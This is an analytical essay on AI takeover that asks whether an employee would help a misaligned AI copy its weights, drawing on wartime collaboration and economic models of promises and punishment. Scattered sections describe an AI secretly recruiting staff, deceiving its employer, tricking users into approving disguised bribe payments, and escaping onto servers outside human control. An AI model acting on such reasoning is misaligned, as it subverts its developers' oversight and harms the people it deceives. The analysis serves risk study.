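In New Jersey during the American War of Independence, the apparent winner changed twice in a few months. *Winning Hearts and Minds* (Wroblewski, 2023) recounts that on 4 October 1776 the new state passed a law that made helping the British army treason, punishable by fines and imprisonment. The British then drove George Washington's army across New Jersey, and by 8 December it had retreated into Pennsylvania.

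On 30 November the British commanders, the brothers Richard and William Howe, offered a full pardon to anyone who signed a declaration of obedience to the king within sixty days. By the end of December they reported that about 4,000 men had accepted, 2,700 of them in New Jersey. Washington wrote to his brothers on 18 December that people there were "making their submissions as fast as they can".

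Washington won at Trenton on 26 December and at Princeton on 3 January. On 25 January he issued a counter-proclamation, which Moore reprints in *Washington's Proclamation* along with a loyalist newspaper's reply. It gave people who had taken British pardons thirty days either to surrender their certificates and swear allegiance to the United States or to move behind British lines. After that, Washington would treat anyone who had done neither as an enemy. The newspaper alleged that when a Dr Brown of Newark asked permission to leave on these terms, Washington's men put him in jail. The newspaper was hostile to Washington, but if the story spread, it would have made his offer of safe passage less believable.

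The first half of this episode fits the formula well. The state's treason law was no milder in December than in October, but thousands of men risked its penalties once the government behind it seemed to be collapsing. The second half is harder to judge, because Wroblewski could find no count of how many of them later swore allegiance to the United States. One who did was Richard Stockton, a signer of the Declaration of Independence, who twice gave in to whoever had power over him. He accepted the pardon in a British jail, then took New Jersey's oaths in December 1777, when the authorities threatened him with legal consequences.

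People who were not prisoners also had an immediate reason to sign. The certificate promised to protect their families and property from the British soldiers around them, which was worth having even if Britain later lost. But many soldiers ignored it, particularly the Hessians, German troops in British service, so people who had signed for protection would have had reason to regret it even without Washington's victories.

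Thousands of people in southern New York also wanted pardons, according to *This Day In History*, and the British stayed in control there until after the peace treaty of 1783. News of Trenton would have improved the Americans' apparent chances in both places, but American soldiers who could enforce Washington's order arrived only in New Jersey. Counting the New Yorkers who renounced their pardons that winter could help separate the effect of the odds from the effect of the soldiers. Without that count, the New Jersey case shows that people changed sides when the armies moved, but not how much their expectations about the war's outcome influenced them.

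People who treated the odds in December as final were badly wrong, since Britain lost the war. An engineer at an AI company could make the same mistake after one alarming week. She might also have less chance to correct it, because nobody can recall a model's weights once the AI has copies on servers humans don't control.

### What collaboration reveals about belief

The men who accepted pardons all signed the same declaration, but for different reasons. Some had presumably wanted Britain to win all along, while others were frightened or wanted to keep their cattle.

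The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, warns against inferring what people want from what they do in a civil war. He distinguishes areas the government controls, areas rebels control and contested areas where neither has full control. People who live under one side's control may help it because they have no alternative. He quotes an account of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where communist organisers would report that 90% of the villagers actively supported the revolution. The government's village chief would report that more than 95% had voted in an election in which anti-communist candidates won almost all the votes, so many of the same people must have been counted in both figures.

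Kalyvas tested his theory of wartime violence in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, by using interviews and court archives to reconstruct the Greek civil war village by village. He studied two counties, with two towns and 58 rural communes (Kalyvas 2012, *Appendix B*). On his account, collaboration depends largely on who controls a place. A villager may think that the rebels will win and still inform on them because government soldiers are in the village now. In the engineer's formula, this kind of control works through the immediate penalty *k*.

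To isolate the effect of the odds, one would need a place where the expected winner changed and the occupying army did not.

### Party members in Norway and the Netherlands

Occupied Norway provides something close to a test of this question. German forces held nearly all of the country from 1940 to 1945, while Germany's prospects first looked excellent and then collapsed. Nasjonal Samling, the Norwegian fascist party that collaborated with them, kept membership records. Norway's statistics office, Statistisk Sentralbyrå, published the totals for the main organisation, excluding its youth wing, in *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954).

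| Date | Members | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1940 | 6,943 | |
| January 1941 | 23,797 | +16,854 |
| January 1942 | 34,434 | +10,637 |
| January 1943 | 41,183 | +6,749 |
| January 1944 | 43,289 | +2,106 |
| October 1944 | 42,444 | −845 |

The party's membership grew more slowly each year and fell slightly in 1944. This fits the idea that fewer people wanted to join the losing side, but it is weak evidence, because growth was already slowing in 1941, when Germany was still winning. The party may have been running out of willing recruits. Local loyalties also mattered. Hedmark and Oppland were the only counties where the rate of collaboration offences was higher in the countryside than in the towns, and the statisticians connect this with the party's relatively strong support there before the war.

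More surprisingly, few people left. In October 1944, after the Allies had liberated Paris, the party's membership was still only 2% below its January figure. These totals hide some turnover, because just over 60,000 people passed through the party during the occupation, and it never had more than about 50,000 members at once, even counting the youth wing.

One possible reason is that the formula compares helping with refusing, and a member in 1944 had already helped. The treason legislation covered anyone who had belonged to the party at any time after 8 April 1940, so resigning didn't undo the offence. After the war, courts rarely punished members who had left before the first treason ordinance of 22 January 1942, but anyone still a member in 1944 had missed that date by two years. As Germany's chances fell, the threat of punishment could discourage new recruits without giving existing members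 much reason to leave. We can't tell from the figures whether members reasoned this way. An AI's helper would be in a similar position after copying the weights, unless the authorities offered some form of pardon.

The Dutch figures are harder to reconcile with the formula. The Dutch Nazi party, the NSB, had about 27,000 members in June 1940 and more than 75,000 in the third quarter of 1941, according to NIOD's *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)*. Membership fell to just over 63,000 by the end of 1943, as Germany's prospects worsened, but rose again to about 74,000 by July 1944, a month after the Normandy landings. People who wanted to be on the winning side probably wouldn't have joined between those dates.

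On 5 September 1944, a rumour spread that the Allies would liberate the Netherlands within hours, and about 65,000 people from collaborators' families fled to Germany. The rumour was false, and much of the country remained under occupation until the following spring. Most of these people fled while the same soldiers were still in control, because of what they believed was about to happen. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that expectations alone can make large numbers of people act. But they fled because it was too late to change sides, and an AI's helpers might have nowhere comparable to go.

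### Afghanistan in 2021

The Afghan army's collapse in 2021 seems to show the formula applying to a whole army. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban, the Islamist movement fighting the Afghan government, to withdraw American troops. In April 2021 President Biden announced that the last of them would leave by September. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. On paper the government still had about 300,000 soldiers and police, though many of these had deserted or never existed.

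Much of the collapse happened through negotiation. Susannah George reported in the *Washington Post* that August that the Taliban had been making deals with local forces since early 2020, often offering money for their weapons. Some men wanted the cash, while others took the American withdrawal as assurance that the Taliban would return to power and wanted to be on the winning side. Each surrender made the next one more likely, as in Apolte's model of spreading disloyalty. A government that was about to fall could not credibly threaten deserters with prison.

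Physical weakness also explains a good deal of the collapse. The US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction later identified the withdrawal of American troops and contractors as the single most important cause. The withdrawal damaged morale, but it also took away air support and the mechanics who kept Afghan aircraft flying. Some units ran out of food and ammunition, which could be enough to explain why they surrendered, whatever punishment they expected later. The early deals are somewhat better evidence that expectations mattered, because they began more than a year before the last Americans left, but American air strikes had already fallen sharply by then.

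The order of events in Afghanistan is worrying for a contest with an AI, because the private deals came before the public collapse, which took nine days. A company might likewise see nothing unusual while an AI recruited its staff one at a time. Afghan soldiers could telephone relatives in the next district to ask who had taken it, but an employee told by an AI that it already controls the company's servers might have to use those same servers to check.

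The engineer starts with one advantage over people in occupied Hungary or Norway, where the occupier recruiting collaborators already ran the country. When the AI makes her an offer, human police, human courts and her employer are still in control. If Kalyvas is right about how much control matters, their control may influence her more than any forecast of who will win, for as long as it lasts.

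## Would a victorious AI reward the people who helped it?

The engineer gets her billion dollars only if the AI wins and then pays her. Her calculation so far has assumed that a victorious AI would pay. If she gives that only a one in ten chance, the reward of 80 in her original example counts as 8, and her break-even odds rise from 50% to 78%.

Someone who helps an AI take over by copying its weights has good reason to doubt that it will reward her. Once the AI has won, it gains nothing more from her by paying. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a promise that was worth making may not be worth keeping. Ordinary debtors have the same incentive to break their promises, but a court can make them pay.

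### Why a ruler might want supporters who can overthrow him

Rulers who win power by force are also tempted not to give their supporters what they owe them. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models this problem with an imaginary island whose ruler collects its income until a challenger arrives and the two sides fight. Each leader brings captains, and the side with more captains is more likely to win.

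A captain bears the cost of fighting straight away but earns his wage only if his leader wins. The lowest yearly wage that persuades him to fight is *c*(*r* + *λ*)/*v*. Here *c* is the cost of fighting, *r* is the rate at which he discounts future pay, *λ* is the expected number of challengers per year and *v* is his leader's chance of winning.

In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, the discount rate is 5% a year, and fighting costs each captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and the lowest wage at which captains will fight is 5 × (0.05 + 0.2)/0.5 = 2.5 a year. Thirty captains cost 75 a year, which leaves the leader 15.

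Once he has won, the leader can go on paying the captains who fought for him or keep everything. If he pays, his position is worth 100 to him, allowing for the battles he may lose later. If he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger throws him out, it is worth 90/0.25 = 360. He would therefore cheat, and captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

Whether he can recruit anyone depends on what the captains can do about cheating:

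- An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, that captain leaves and the others never hear of it. In the example, such a leader can't credibly recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains.
- A leader with a weak court brings his captains together, so they all find out and all desert him when the next challenger arrives. This raises the limit to about 16.
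- A leader with a strong court has captains who can bring him down at once. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, while paying is worth 100. He can recruit against rivals with up to 38 captains, and if every leader has a strong court, each ends up with 30.

A leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to remove him. Myerson recognises that some tyrants, such as Stalin, abused their own courtiers, but he treats them as exceptions whose early supporters must have misjudged them. An AI's helpers could misjudge it in the same way.

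An AI that recruited employees in secret would be like Myerson's absolute leader. Each helper would talk only to the AI, and none would know whether it had kept its word to the others. They could form a court by finding one another and meeting, but that would make them much easier for investigators to catch. Myerson suggests that clandestine organisations such as al-Qaeda may need a secure base so that activists can meet their leaders and learn to trust them.

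### Who could hold a victorious AI to its word?

After a takeover as Christiano defines it, humans couldn't remove the AI, so they couldn't act as a strong court. They might still act as a weak one if the AI expected to need their help again. In Myerson's model, a leader with a weak court and an even chance in each battle can credibly promise supporters at most 40% of his income if a challenger comes every five years. The limit falls to about 8% if one comes every century, about 1% if one comes every thousand years, and zero if none will ever come.

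Even 1% of the world economy's output, which is more than 100 trillion dollars a year, would be plenty to reward a handful of helpers. The harder condition is that the AI must lose support it will later need if it cheats them. If nobody hears that the AI didn't pay an engineer who helped it, or if the people who hear have nothing to offer the AI, she has no leverage over it.

Several different AIs that took power together might make a better court, because each would depend on the others' promises and they might be able to bring down one that broke its word. But they might not care how it treated a human. Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat people whom his courtiers regard as aliens without losing the courtiers' trust, and the AIs could easily regard human helpers that way. An AI would have more to lose by cheating a human if it had often assured its allies that it kept every promise,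 including promises to humans, because they might then worry that it would cheat them too. Copies of the AI would presumably share its goals and have little reason to take the engineer's side.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that cares nothing for humans and is too strong for them to punish, but has rivals to whom people can flee. Suppose that if it takes everything now, it gains 100, but people leave and it gets only 20 in each later period. If it takes a moderate share instead, they stay and it gets 60 every period. Restraint gives it 40 less now and 40 more in every later period, so it holds back if it values each period at least half as much as the one before.

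The same calculation applies to an AI without rivals if people who have lost everything stop producing. Thompson adds that a patient AI might commit to limits on what it takes, for example with a fixed tax schedule, because people who feel secure produce more.

In these two cases, the AI still gives nothing in return for what it can take. It spares people because of what they will produce later, but the engineer has already made her contribution. She would benefit only indirectly, if the AI wanted millions of other people to believe its promises and thought cheating her would damage its reputation.

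### Would it pay anyway?

The best argument for payment is that it would cost the AI very little. A billion dollars is less than one part in 100,000 of the world's annual economic output. If refusing to pay the engineer raised the AI's chance of later losing everything by even one in 100,000, it would do better to pay her.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), however, models an AI that neither cares about humans nor needs them, and that humans cannot hurt. Any resources it leaves to humans, even a small amount, are resources it can't use for its own goal. An AI whose goal needed only a limited amount would hardly notice the loss, but one that wanted as much as possible would always have another use for those resources.

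An AI might also reward its helpers because it is disposed to keep promises. Developers train models to be honest, and a misaligned AI could retain some of that honesty. But the model making the engineer this offer is also deceiving her employer, which is evidence against its honesty. It might be honest only with its allies, but she can't check. Researchers can't reliably tell from a model's weights whether it would keep a promise. Even if they could, the model could retrain itself after winning.

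A different AI might also win. A more capable model might overtake the engineer's within months, and it would have promised her nothing and might not share the first model's goals. When she estimates her chance of a reward, she should count only the outcomes in which the winning AI accepts that it owes her one.

### What is a helper worth after the takeover?

The engineer has shown that she will betray an employer for enough money, which gives the AI a reason to keep her away from anything important, but less reason to leave her unpaid. If the AI still had rivals, a cheated helper might go to them, so paying her could be safer. Without rivals, she would be harmless because she would have nobody else to sell her services to, but the AI would also have no further use for her.

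A helper's bargaining position may be weak even before she helps. In a result from November 2026, Mohseni considers an AI that needs help that any of several identical groups of people could supply. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI deals with the group that asks for the least. If one group asks for more than it would get without a deal, another can ask for slightly less and take its place. The only stable outcome is that every group, including the one that helps, gets exactly what it would have got without a deal. This holds no matter how much the AI needs the help.

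For example, suppose each of two engineers would end up with 10 if she refused, and the help is worth 10,000 to the AI. If one asks for 5,000, the other can ask for 4,999, and they keep undercutting each other down to 10. If instead one would end up with 10 and the other with 30, the deal would be worth at most 30 to whoever got it.

In the model, people also end up worse off without a deal than they were before AI existed. A helper could therefore accept a deal that leaves her worse off than if the AI had never been built.

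The result assumes that at least two groups could help the AI, that the AI doesn't care about humans, and that the groups don't agree to hold out for more. A coalition that controlled the supply of help could get more. The payoffs are also net of costs, so the AI would still have to compensate a helper for risking prison. The result limits the reward the AI would agree to, but doesn't show whether the AI would deliver it.

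The model probably fits some helpers better than others. Hundreds of employees might be able to ignore an alarm, while only two or three could copy the weights. The AI also can't collect bids openly, because anyone it approaches might report it. That gives the first well-placed person it asks more bargaining power than she would have in the model.

In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a group making up 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for the group, its members stay better off than before AI until the AI can produce more than about 92% as much without human cooperation as with it. That figure depends on the numbers chosen for the example. An engineer with unique access has a similar advantage but loses it much sooner, when the upload finishes.

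### Living under an alien regime

A thought experiment can set aside some of the engineer's natural loyalty by placing a person under the rule of aliens whose values are foreign to her. The aliens are building AI, and they are about as good at coordinating and keeping promises as humans are today. Both the aliens and their AI offer to reward her for her help.

She might reasonably choose the AI. The aliens she deals with may sincerely want to repay her, but after the victory their leaders might quarrel, forget or lose office. An AI in firm control of the future could at least carry out its decisions. If she would trust the AI over the aliens for this reason, an engineer might likewise trust it over a human government.

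If people can trust an AI to repay them for help with a takeover, they can presumably trust it in ordinary trade too. It could sell its work, buy property and slowly come to dominate the economy while humans retired on the wealth it created, so it would have much less reason to seize power by force. Someone who expects a catastrophe because a powerful AI would have no reason to keep agreements with humans can't easily count on it to repay them for helping.

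As long as humans could punish it, a patient, dishonest AI would keep its promises just as an honest one would. It would lose that incentive once humans could no longer punish it, so the promises that AIs had already kept would not show whether a victorious AI would reward its helpers.

An AI takeover could be a catastrophe for most people and still bring rewards for those who helped, since rewarding five people would take far fewer resources than sharing the world with eight billion. But the AI would still need a motive to reward the five, and being good at carrying out its decisions doesn't by itself give it one.

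### When humans make the promises

Humans could also offer rewards to a misaligned AI that refused to help other AIs take over. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an essay written to provoke disagreement, recommends promising such AIs very large rewards after humans have won. By then, better tools might reveal which AIs had really cooperated. On its account, an AI that cares only about the outcome should cooperate if

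*hH* > *x*(*W* − *H*) + (1 − *h*)*B*.

Suppose an AI values the reward humans promise it at 50, a takeover at 100, and the reward it expects from other AIs if they win at 30, and that its defection would raise the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points. The AI then cooperates only if it gives humans more than about a 41% chance of winning. Human promises to AIs therefore weaken as the AI side's prospects improve, just as human threats against the engineer do.

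*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* lists reasons why victorious humans might pay: the cost would be low, there is a moral case for honouring a promise, and many of the people who made it might still be alive. AIs that had taken power, by contrast, might not care about promises and might want every resource they could get. But the essay concedes that no human commitment would be close to certain.

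Humans also have institutions that could make their promises more believable. An AI is not a legal person and can't sue, but a company could put money into a foundation whose trustees had a duty to spend it on the AI's behalf. The AI would need to trust the trustees more than the company. It might still suspect that the offer was a test, since developers often put models in invented situations. The foundation would also protect the AI's reward only while humans stayed in control, because a hostile AI that took over could seize the money.

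The engineer has no such foundation to rely on. If a bank or a lawyer held her payment until the AI won, the AI would have to find the money first, and human authorities could freeze it while she waited.

The essay also recommends rewarding some AIs immediately. An AI that admitted to being misaligned might receive computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cared about. These rewards would give other AIs some evidence that humans keep their word. A misaligned AI could use the same method to win the trust of human helpers.

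### Payment in advance

If the AI pays the engineer before she helps, she no longer has to wonder whether it will win or keep its word. In Myerson's model, an absolute leader who can easily replace his captains has to pay each new one in advance. The payment shows that he hasn't hired more captains than he will want to keep. The safer he expects to be after his victory, the more he has to pay up front. In the example, a challenger arrives every five years on average, so the payment is five years' wages. If one arrived every century, it would be a hundred years' wages.

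Thompson shows why even an AI that could steal anything might pay in advance. It can't steal what people haven't yet produced, and they can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays them. If trade is worth 100 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 60, it pays in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the trade's value by no more than 40%. The engineer can likewise withhold her help until the AI pays her, because it can't benefit from that help before she gives it.

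If the AI pays her in advance, it has to trust her instead. She could take the money and report the offer. In Thompson's model, people keep their side of the deal because the AI would otherwise take what little they have, but a weak AI can't do that. It could threaten to expose her for accepting the money, or pay in instalments so that neither side ever had much to lose by trusting the other.

The AI also needs the means to reward its helpers. By late 2026, ordinary consumers were giving AI agents limited access to their money. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

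OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment system for Dots AI agents, on 13 November. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how it works. The user adds a card, and the agent prepares a purchase. The user then checks the items and the total and approves the payment with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the card number, and the system keeps a record. The Wallet is available only in the United States, where it reached the $20 plan in December, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Some businesses don't want AI agents as customers. Amazon, for example, has blocked Meta's rival agent, Muse, from shopping on its site.

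An agent that wanted to bribe someone through the Wallet would have to trick its user into approving the payment, perhaps by disguising it as an ordinary purchase. This may become easier, because OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on the amount, type or time period. An agent could then spend small sums without asking each time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI have also discussed letting coding agents buy computing power. An AI that could rent its own servers would have one less reason to ask for human help.

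None of this would give the model in the engineer's story a billion dollars, or even the smaller advance that would compensate her for risking prison. The model would have to earn or steal the money, or offer her something else, such as doing her job or giving her valuable information. Limits on what AIs can own and spend would make large advances harder to pay.

A large payment would also make her more likely to be caught, because it would leave a trail while human banks and police were still working. But if she received ten million dollars from a model that was supposed to have no money, she would learn that it was more capable than her employer believed, and might raise her estimate of its chances of winning.

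## Would a victorious humanity punish those who helped the AI?

The human threat has much the same weakness as the AI's promise. So far, the engineer has assumed that if humans win and catch her, they will certainly send her to prison. But by then the AI will have lost, and prison can't undo what she did. Trying and imprisoning her would cost money, and the winners might also lose the help of someone who knows the defeated model unusually well. If she expects them to let her go, their threat won't deter her.

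### Why winners might not bother

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate time inconsistency with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and nobody would if people believed it would never build dams to protect the houses. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, the government will think dams are worth the cost. So people build there, and the government then protects them with dams.

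In the paper's two-period model, people's decisions in the first period depend partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. The best plan takes account of how the later policy affects those decisions. Once the second period arrives, the decisions have already been made, so a government that chooses afresh ignores that effect. It will keep to the original plan only if the earlier decisions didn't depend on the later policy or didn't matter. It may abandon the plan even if it isn't shortsighted and people can't predict its policy perfectly.

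Suppose the engineer's help would do humanity 100 units of harm, and punishing her would do another 5. A threat that deters her prevents the 100 units and does no harm itself. If she helps anyway and humans win, punishing her adds 5 units of harm and prevents none, so mercy is the better choice. If she knows this in advance, she has little reason to fear the threat.

This example assumes that the contest happens only once. If other misaligned AIs might later try to recruit other employees, punishing her would warn those employees. A one in ten chance of deterring someone who would do as much harm is worth 10, twice what is lost by punishing her. Humans who won and then stopped building advanced AI would therefore have less reason to punish her than humans who kept building it.

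Winners may also punish people out of anger, whether or not it does any good. The punishment would then depend heavily on how long the anger lasts.

### The purges after 1945

Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and France all punished collaborators after the Second World War and later softened the punishments. Most of the Norwegian figures below come from Seemann (2019), *The Penalty of ‘Loss of Civil Rights’ during the Norwegian Treason Trials, 1945-1953*. The counts of Belgian files and executions come from Conway (1997), *Justice in Post-War Belgium*. The totals for punishments and prison sentences in Belgium and the Netherlands come from Huyse (2009), *Belgian and Dutch Purges after World War II Compared*, and the number of Dutch executions comes from HistoryCentral's *Retribution*.

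| | Norway | Belgium | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | over 90,000 | 405,067 | about 425,000 | about 300,000 |
| Convictions and other official punishments | 46,085 | about 80,000 | about 110,000 | about 95,000 |
| Prison sentences | about 18,000 | 48,000 | 51,000 | about 38,000 |
| Prison sentences per 100,000 inhabitants | 600 | 580 | 550 | 95 |
| Executions after trial | 37, including 12 Germans | 242 | 40 | about 1,500 |
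| Later leniency | Pardons from 1948; voting rights restored 1950–63 | First measures 1946–47; many early releases in the early 1950s; no general amnesty | First measures 1946–47; quick release for most detainees | Amnesty laws in 1947, 1951 and 1953 |

The figures in the top row are the least comparable, because the Belgian figure counts files and the Dutch figure counts people with files. A neighbour's rumour could be enough to open a file in either country. The French totals may be too low. Rousso (1992) argued in *L'épuration en France* that the sources historians had relied on understated the scale of the legal purge. The French totals also leave out roughly 9,000 people whom resistance fighters and others killed without a proper trial, mostly before or during the liberation.

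The number of people held in French prisons for collaboration fell from more than 40,000 in early 1945 to 20,000 in 1947, 10,000 in 1949 and fewer than 1,000 in 1954, according to Académie de Rennes' *La Libération ! Quelle libération pour les femmes en 1945 ?* (2024). Pierrat (2018) lists the three amnesty laws that accompanied this decline.

Norway is the clearest example of a government abandoning a threat soon after winning. In December 1944 its government in exile decreed that any collaborator sentenced to more than six months in prison would also lose "public trust". This meant losing the right to vote, hold office, serve in the armed forces, work in a licensed profession, or own land or company shares. On 3 August 1945, twelve weeks after the liberation, the government made this penalty optional. The Justice Ministry said the decree's main function had been symbolic. Courts imposed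 the full penalty on only 48 people.

The ministry feared that the courts would find parts of the decree unconstitutional. It had also discovered that the Norwegian fascist party had far more members than the exiles had estimated, and it worried about what would happen to a country that shut so many people out of public life. The Supreme Court had similar doubts, and in September 1945 it restored some rights to five men who had belonged to the party and its paramilitary groups, so that they wouldn't find "all roads closed" after prison.

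Seemann argues that the wartime threat was aimed largely at loyal Norwegians, who might otherwise have lynched collaborators after the liberation. By August that danger had mostly passed, so the threat had already achieved this purpose. Norway is therefore an imperfect test of whether governments carry out threats meant for collaborators, although the exiles hoped to deter collaborators too. Historians also disagree about how far Norway retreated from the threat overall. Baard Herman Borge and Lars-Erik Vaale argue that the trials broadly followed the wartime plan, and Seemann accepts that they may be right about everything except the loss of rights.

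Belgium was at first quick to punish collaborators. Since 1863 its heads of state had pardoned almost everyone condemned to death, but between 1944 and 1950 it executed 242 collaborators. For *The ultimate punishment*, Luyten, Horvat and colleagues (2023) built a database of 1,214 people who were in court when judges condemned them to death for collaboration. About one in five of them were executed by firing squad.

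Their chances of mercy depended heavily on when the minister of justice decided their case. Until the spring of 1946, ministers usually followed the advice of the chief military prosecutor, who tended to oppose mercy. From April 1946 to 1952, the prosecutor's office still opposed mercy in 80% of cases, but 81% of final decisions spared the prisoner. The change probably didn't happen because later cases were less serious, since the prosecutors should then have become more lenient too. Delay also helped the prisoners. No law set a deadline for these decisions, and ministers in shaky governments put them off.

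After liberation, Belgium and France at first extended the loss of civil rights for collaborators, while Norway was already cutting it back.

### Who paid and who didn't

The Belgian authorities considered more than importance when deciding which collaborators to execute. Luyten and colleagues found that nine in ten of those executed were in some way responsible for deaths. About a quarter had worked as auxiliaries for the German police, hunting down resistance fighters, Jews and people avoiding forced labour. In Courcelles, collaborators murdered 27 civilians to avenge the killing of a mayor who had sided with the Germans, and Belgium later executed 27 of the 80 perpetrators. The prosecutors argued that communities that had suffered such violence would lose confidence in the courts if the killers lived.

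Unlike this kind of crime, copying a file leaves no witnesses who want justice. The engineer would leave traces in access logs, but the AI might be able to alter them. Even if investigators identified her from the logs, jurors might struggle to connect an upload with the deaths that followed.

Many other collaborators were safer because there were so many of them. Before the war, Norwegian criminal courts handled five or six thousand cases a year, so 90,000 treason cases would have taken them at least fifteen years. The exiles had foreseen some of this, and favored the loss of civil rights as a punishment partly because it cost the state nothing. They thought it might be as severe as three years in prison. Courts would not have this problem if an AI had only a few dozen helpers.

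Skills protected people too. The Belgian prime minister, Achille Van Acker, promised in February 1945 to strike "fast and hard" at those guilty of wartime crimes. Three months later his government narrowed the definition of economic collaboration, partly to keep investigations from holding up industry and farming. Norway began letting thousands of convicted collaborators return to their professions in 1949 because it needed their labour. The United States recruited more than 1,500 German scientists, engineers and technicians, including Wernher von Braun, whose V-2 rockets had been built by concentration camp prisoners. An engineer who could explain what a defeated AI had been trying to do might be just as useful.

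Public anger, however, made punishment more likely. Conway writes that, at least until the summer of 1945, the Belgian public wanted harsher punishment than any major party did. His evidence comes partly from military censors, who read thousands of private letters a week. They may have exaggerated a feeling they shared, but the government's failure to satisfy this demand helped to bring it down in February 1945. As long as voters felt this way, politicians risked losing support if they showed mercy, which made the threat of punishment more credible than the flood-plain argument suggests. Political leaders lost interest in punishment sooner than the public did. By December, Van Acker was telling an audience that a country could not rebuild on hatred.

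If humans narrowly defeated an AI that had killed many people, its helpers would probably face at least as much anger. But if a company stopped the copying on the first night, the public might never hear of it. The company might quietly dismiss the engineer rather than explain in court how its model had recruited her.

### The Confederates

The victors in the American Civil War were far more forgiving. In 1864 Andrew Johnson declared that treason "must be made odious". He became president the following April, and six weeks later he pardoned most former Confederates who would swear loyalty to the Union. The offer excluded fourteen groups, including senior officers and rebels with more than $20,000 of property, but Johnson later individually pardoned about 13,500 people in these groups. At Christmas 1868 he pardoned the rest.

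Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, spent two years in prison but never stood trial for treason. The historian Cynthia Nicoletti argues in *Secession on Trial* (2017) that the government feared a Virginia jury would acquit him, which would seem to declare secession lawful. The army did hang Henry Wirz, who had commanded the Andersonville prison camp, where nearly 13,000 Union prisoners died. As in Belgium, the charge that led to an execution was for violence against particular victims, not disloyalty.

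The Constitution's Fourteenth Amendment then barred former officials who had joined the rebellion from public office, but in 1872 Congress lifted the ban for all but a few hundred of them. By the end of the following year, Alexander Stephens, the Confederacy's vice-president, was serving in the House of Representatives. Freed slaves suffered most of the harm from this leniency as former Confederates regained control of the southern states.

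The North had to share a country with millions of people who had supported the rebellion. Norway's collaborators were a small and hated minority, and an AI's helpers presumably would be too. That is a reason to expect the engineer to be treated more like the collaborators than like Davis.

Davis's case also shows how a very harsh threat can deter less than a milder one. Suppose the engineer rates the harm of execution at 1,000 and of prison at 300, and expects the winners to execute only one in five of those who face a capital charge. If the other four go to prison, as most of Belgium's reprieved prisoners did, her expected harm from a capital charge is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 300 = 440. If they go free because jurors refuse to convict, it is only 200. In that case, a threat of ordinary prison that courts carry out nine times in ten would deter her more, because its expected harm is 270.

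### Certainty and severity in ordinary crime

In the engineer's formula, doubling the chance of catching her has the same effect as doubling her punishment. Studies of ordinary crime suggest that the chance of getting caught matters more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed them in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that making long sentences longer deters few additional people. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review written for economists, similarly concluded that hiring more police reduces crime, but that the evidence for tougher sentences is weaker.

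Some of that evidence comes from Florida, where offenders face much harsher punishment once they turn 18. Lee and McCrary estimated that offending fell by only about 2% at that age. Severity does have some effect, though. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who committed a new crime would serve the rest of their old sentence on top of the new one. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova found that each extra month left on the old sentence reduced the chance of reoffending by about 1.3%.

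Longer prison sentences add so little partly because people care less about the distant future. If the engineer discounts each year by 10%, twenty years in prison weigh as much as about 8.5 years would without discounting, and forty years weigh as much as about 9.8. Doubling the sentence therefore strengthens the threat by only 15%, while doubling the chance of catching her doubles it.

These findings apply only partly to a contest with an AI. Burglars learn the risks from their own arrests and those of their friends, but nobody has helped an AI take over before, so the engineer has to guess at hers. Many offenders in these studies were young and impulsive, while the engineer might have weeks to think and might take the length of the sentence more seriously than they did. The studies also compare more policing with less in places with working courts, whereas an AI victory could remove the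 courts.

Occupied Denmark is a closer parallel. In September 1944 German forces arrested much of the Danish police, and robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Johannes Andenæs, a Norwegian criminal lawyer, noted that fraud and embezzlement did not rise in the same way. He suggested this was because the culprit is usually obvious once someone discovers the crime. Copying a model's weights is like embezzlement in this respect, as long as the logs survive.

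### How much is the threat worth?

Threats against collaborators were not mostly empty, despite the pardons. Courts in the four countries in the table handed down about 155,000 prison sentences, and many people spent years in prison before they were pardoned. In Norway, 44,406 of the 46,085 people sentenced lost at least some of their civil rights. Early release also weakens a threat by less than the reduction in prison time suggests, because people discount later years more heavily. At the same 10% discount rate, serving five years of a twenty-year sentence is about 45% as bad as serving all of it.

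For many Norwegians the consequences were worse than the government intended. Workers went on strike rather than work alongside former party members, and elderly collaborators lost their pensions under old laws that the exiles had overlooked. In October 1945 Andenæs warned the public that people who had received only a fine and a loss of rights should not be condemned to "lifelong unemployment and social ruin". A government that pardons a collaborator can't make his neighbours forgive him. In April 1946 Hungary executed the former interior minister who had dismissed the Allied warnings as a bluff in 1944.

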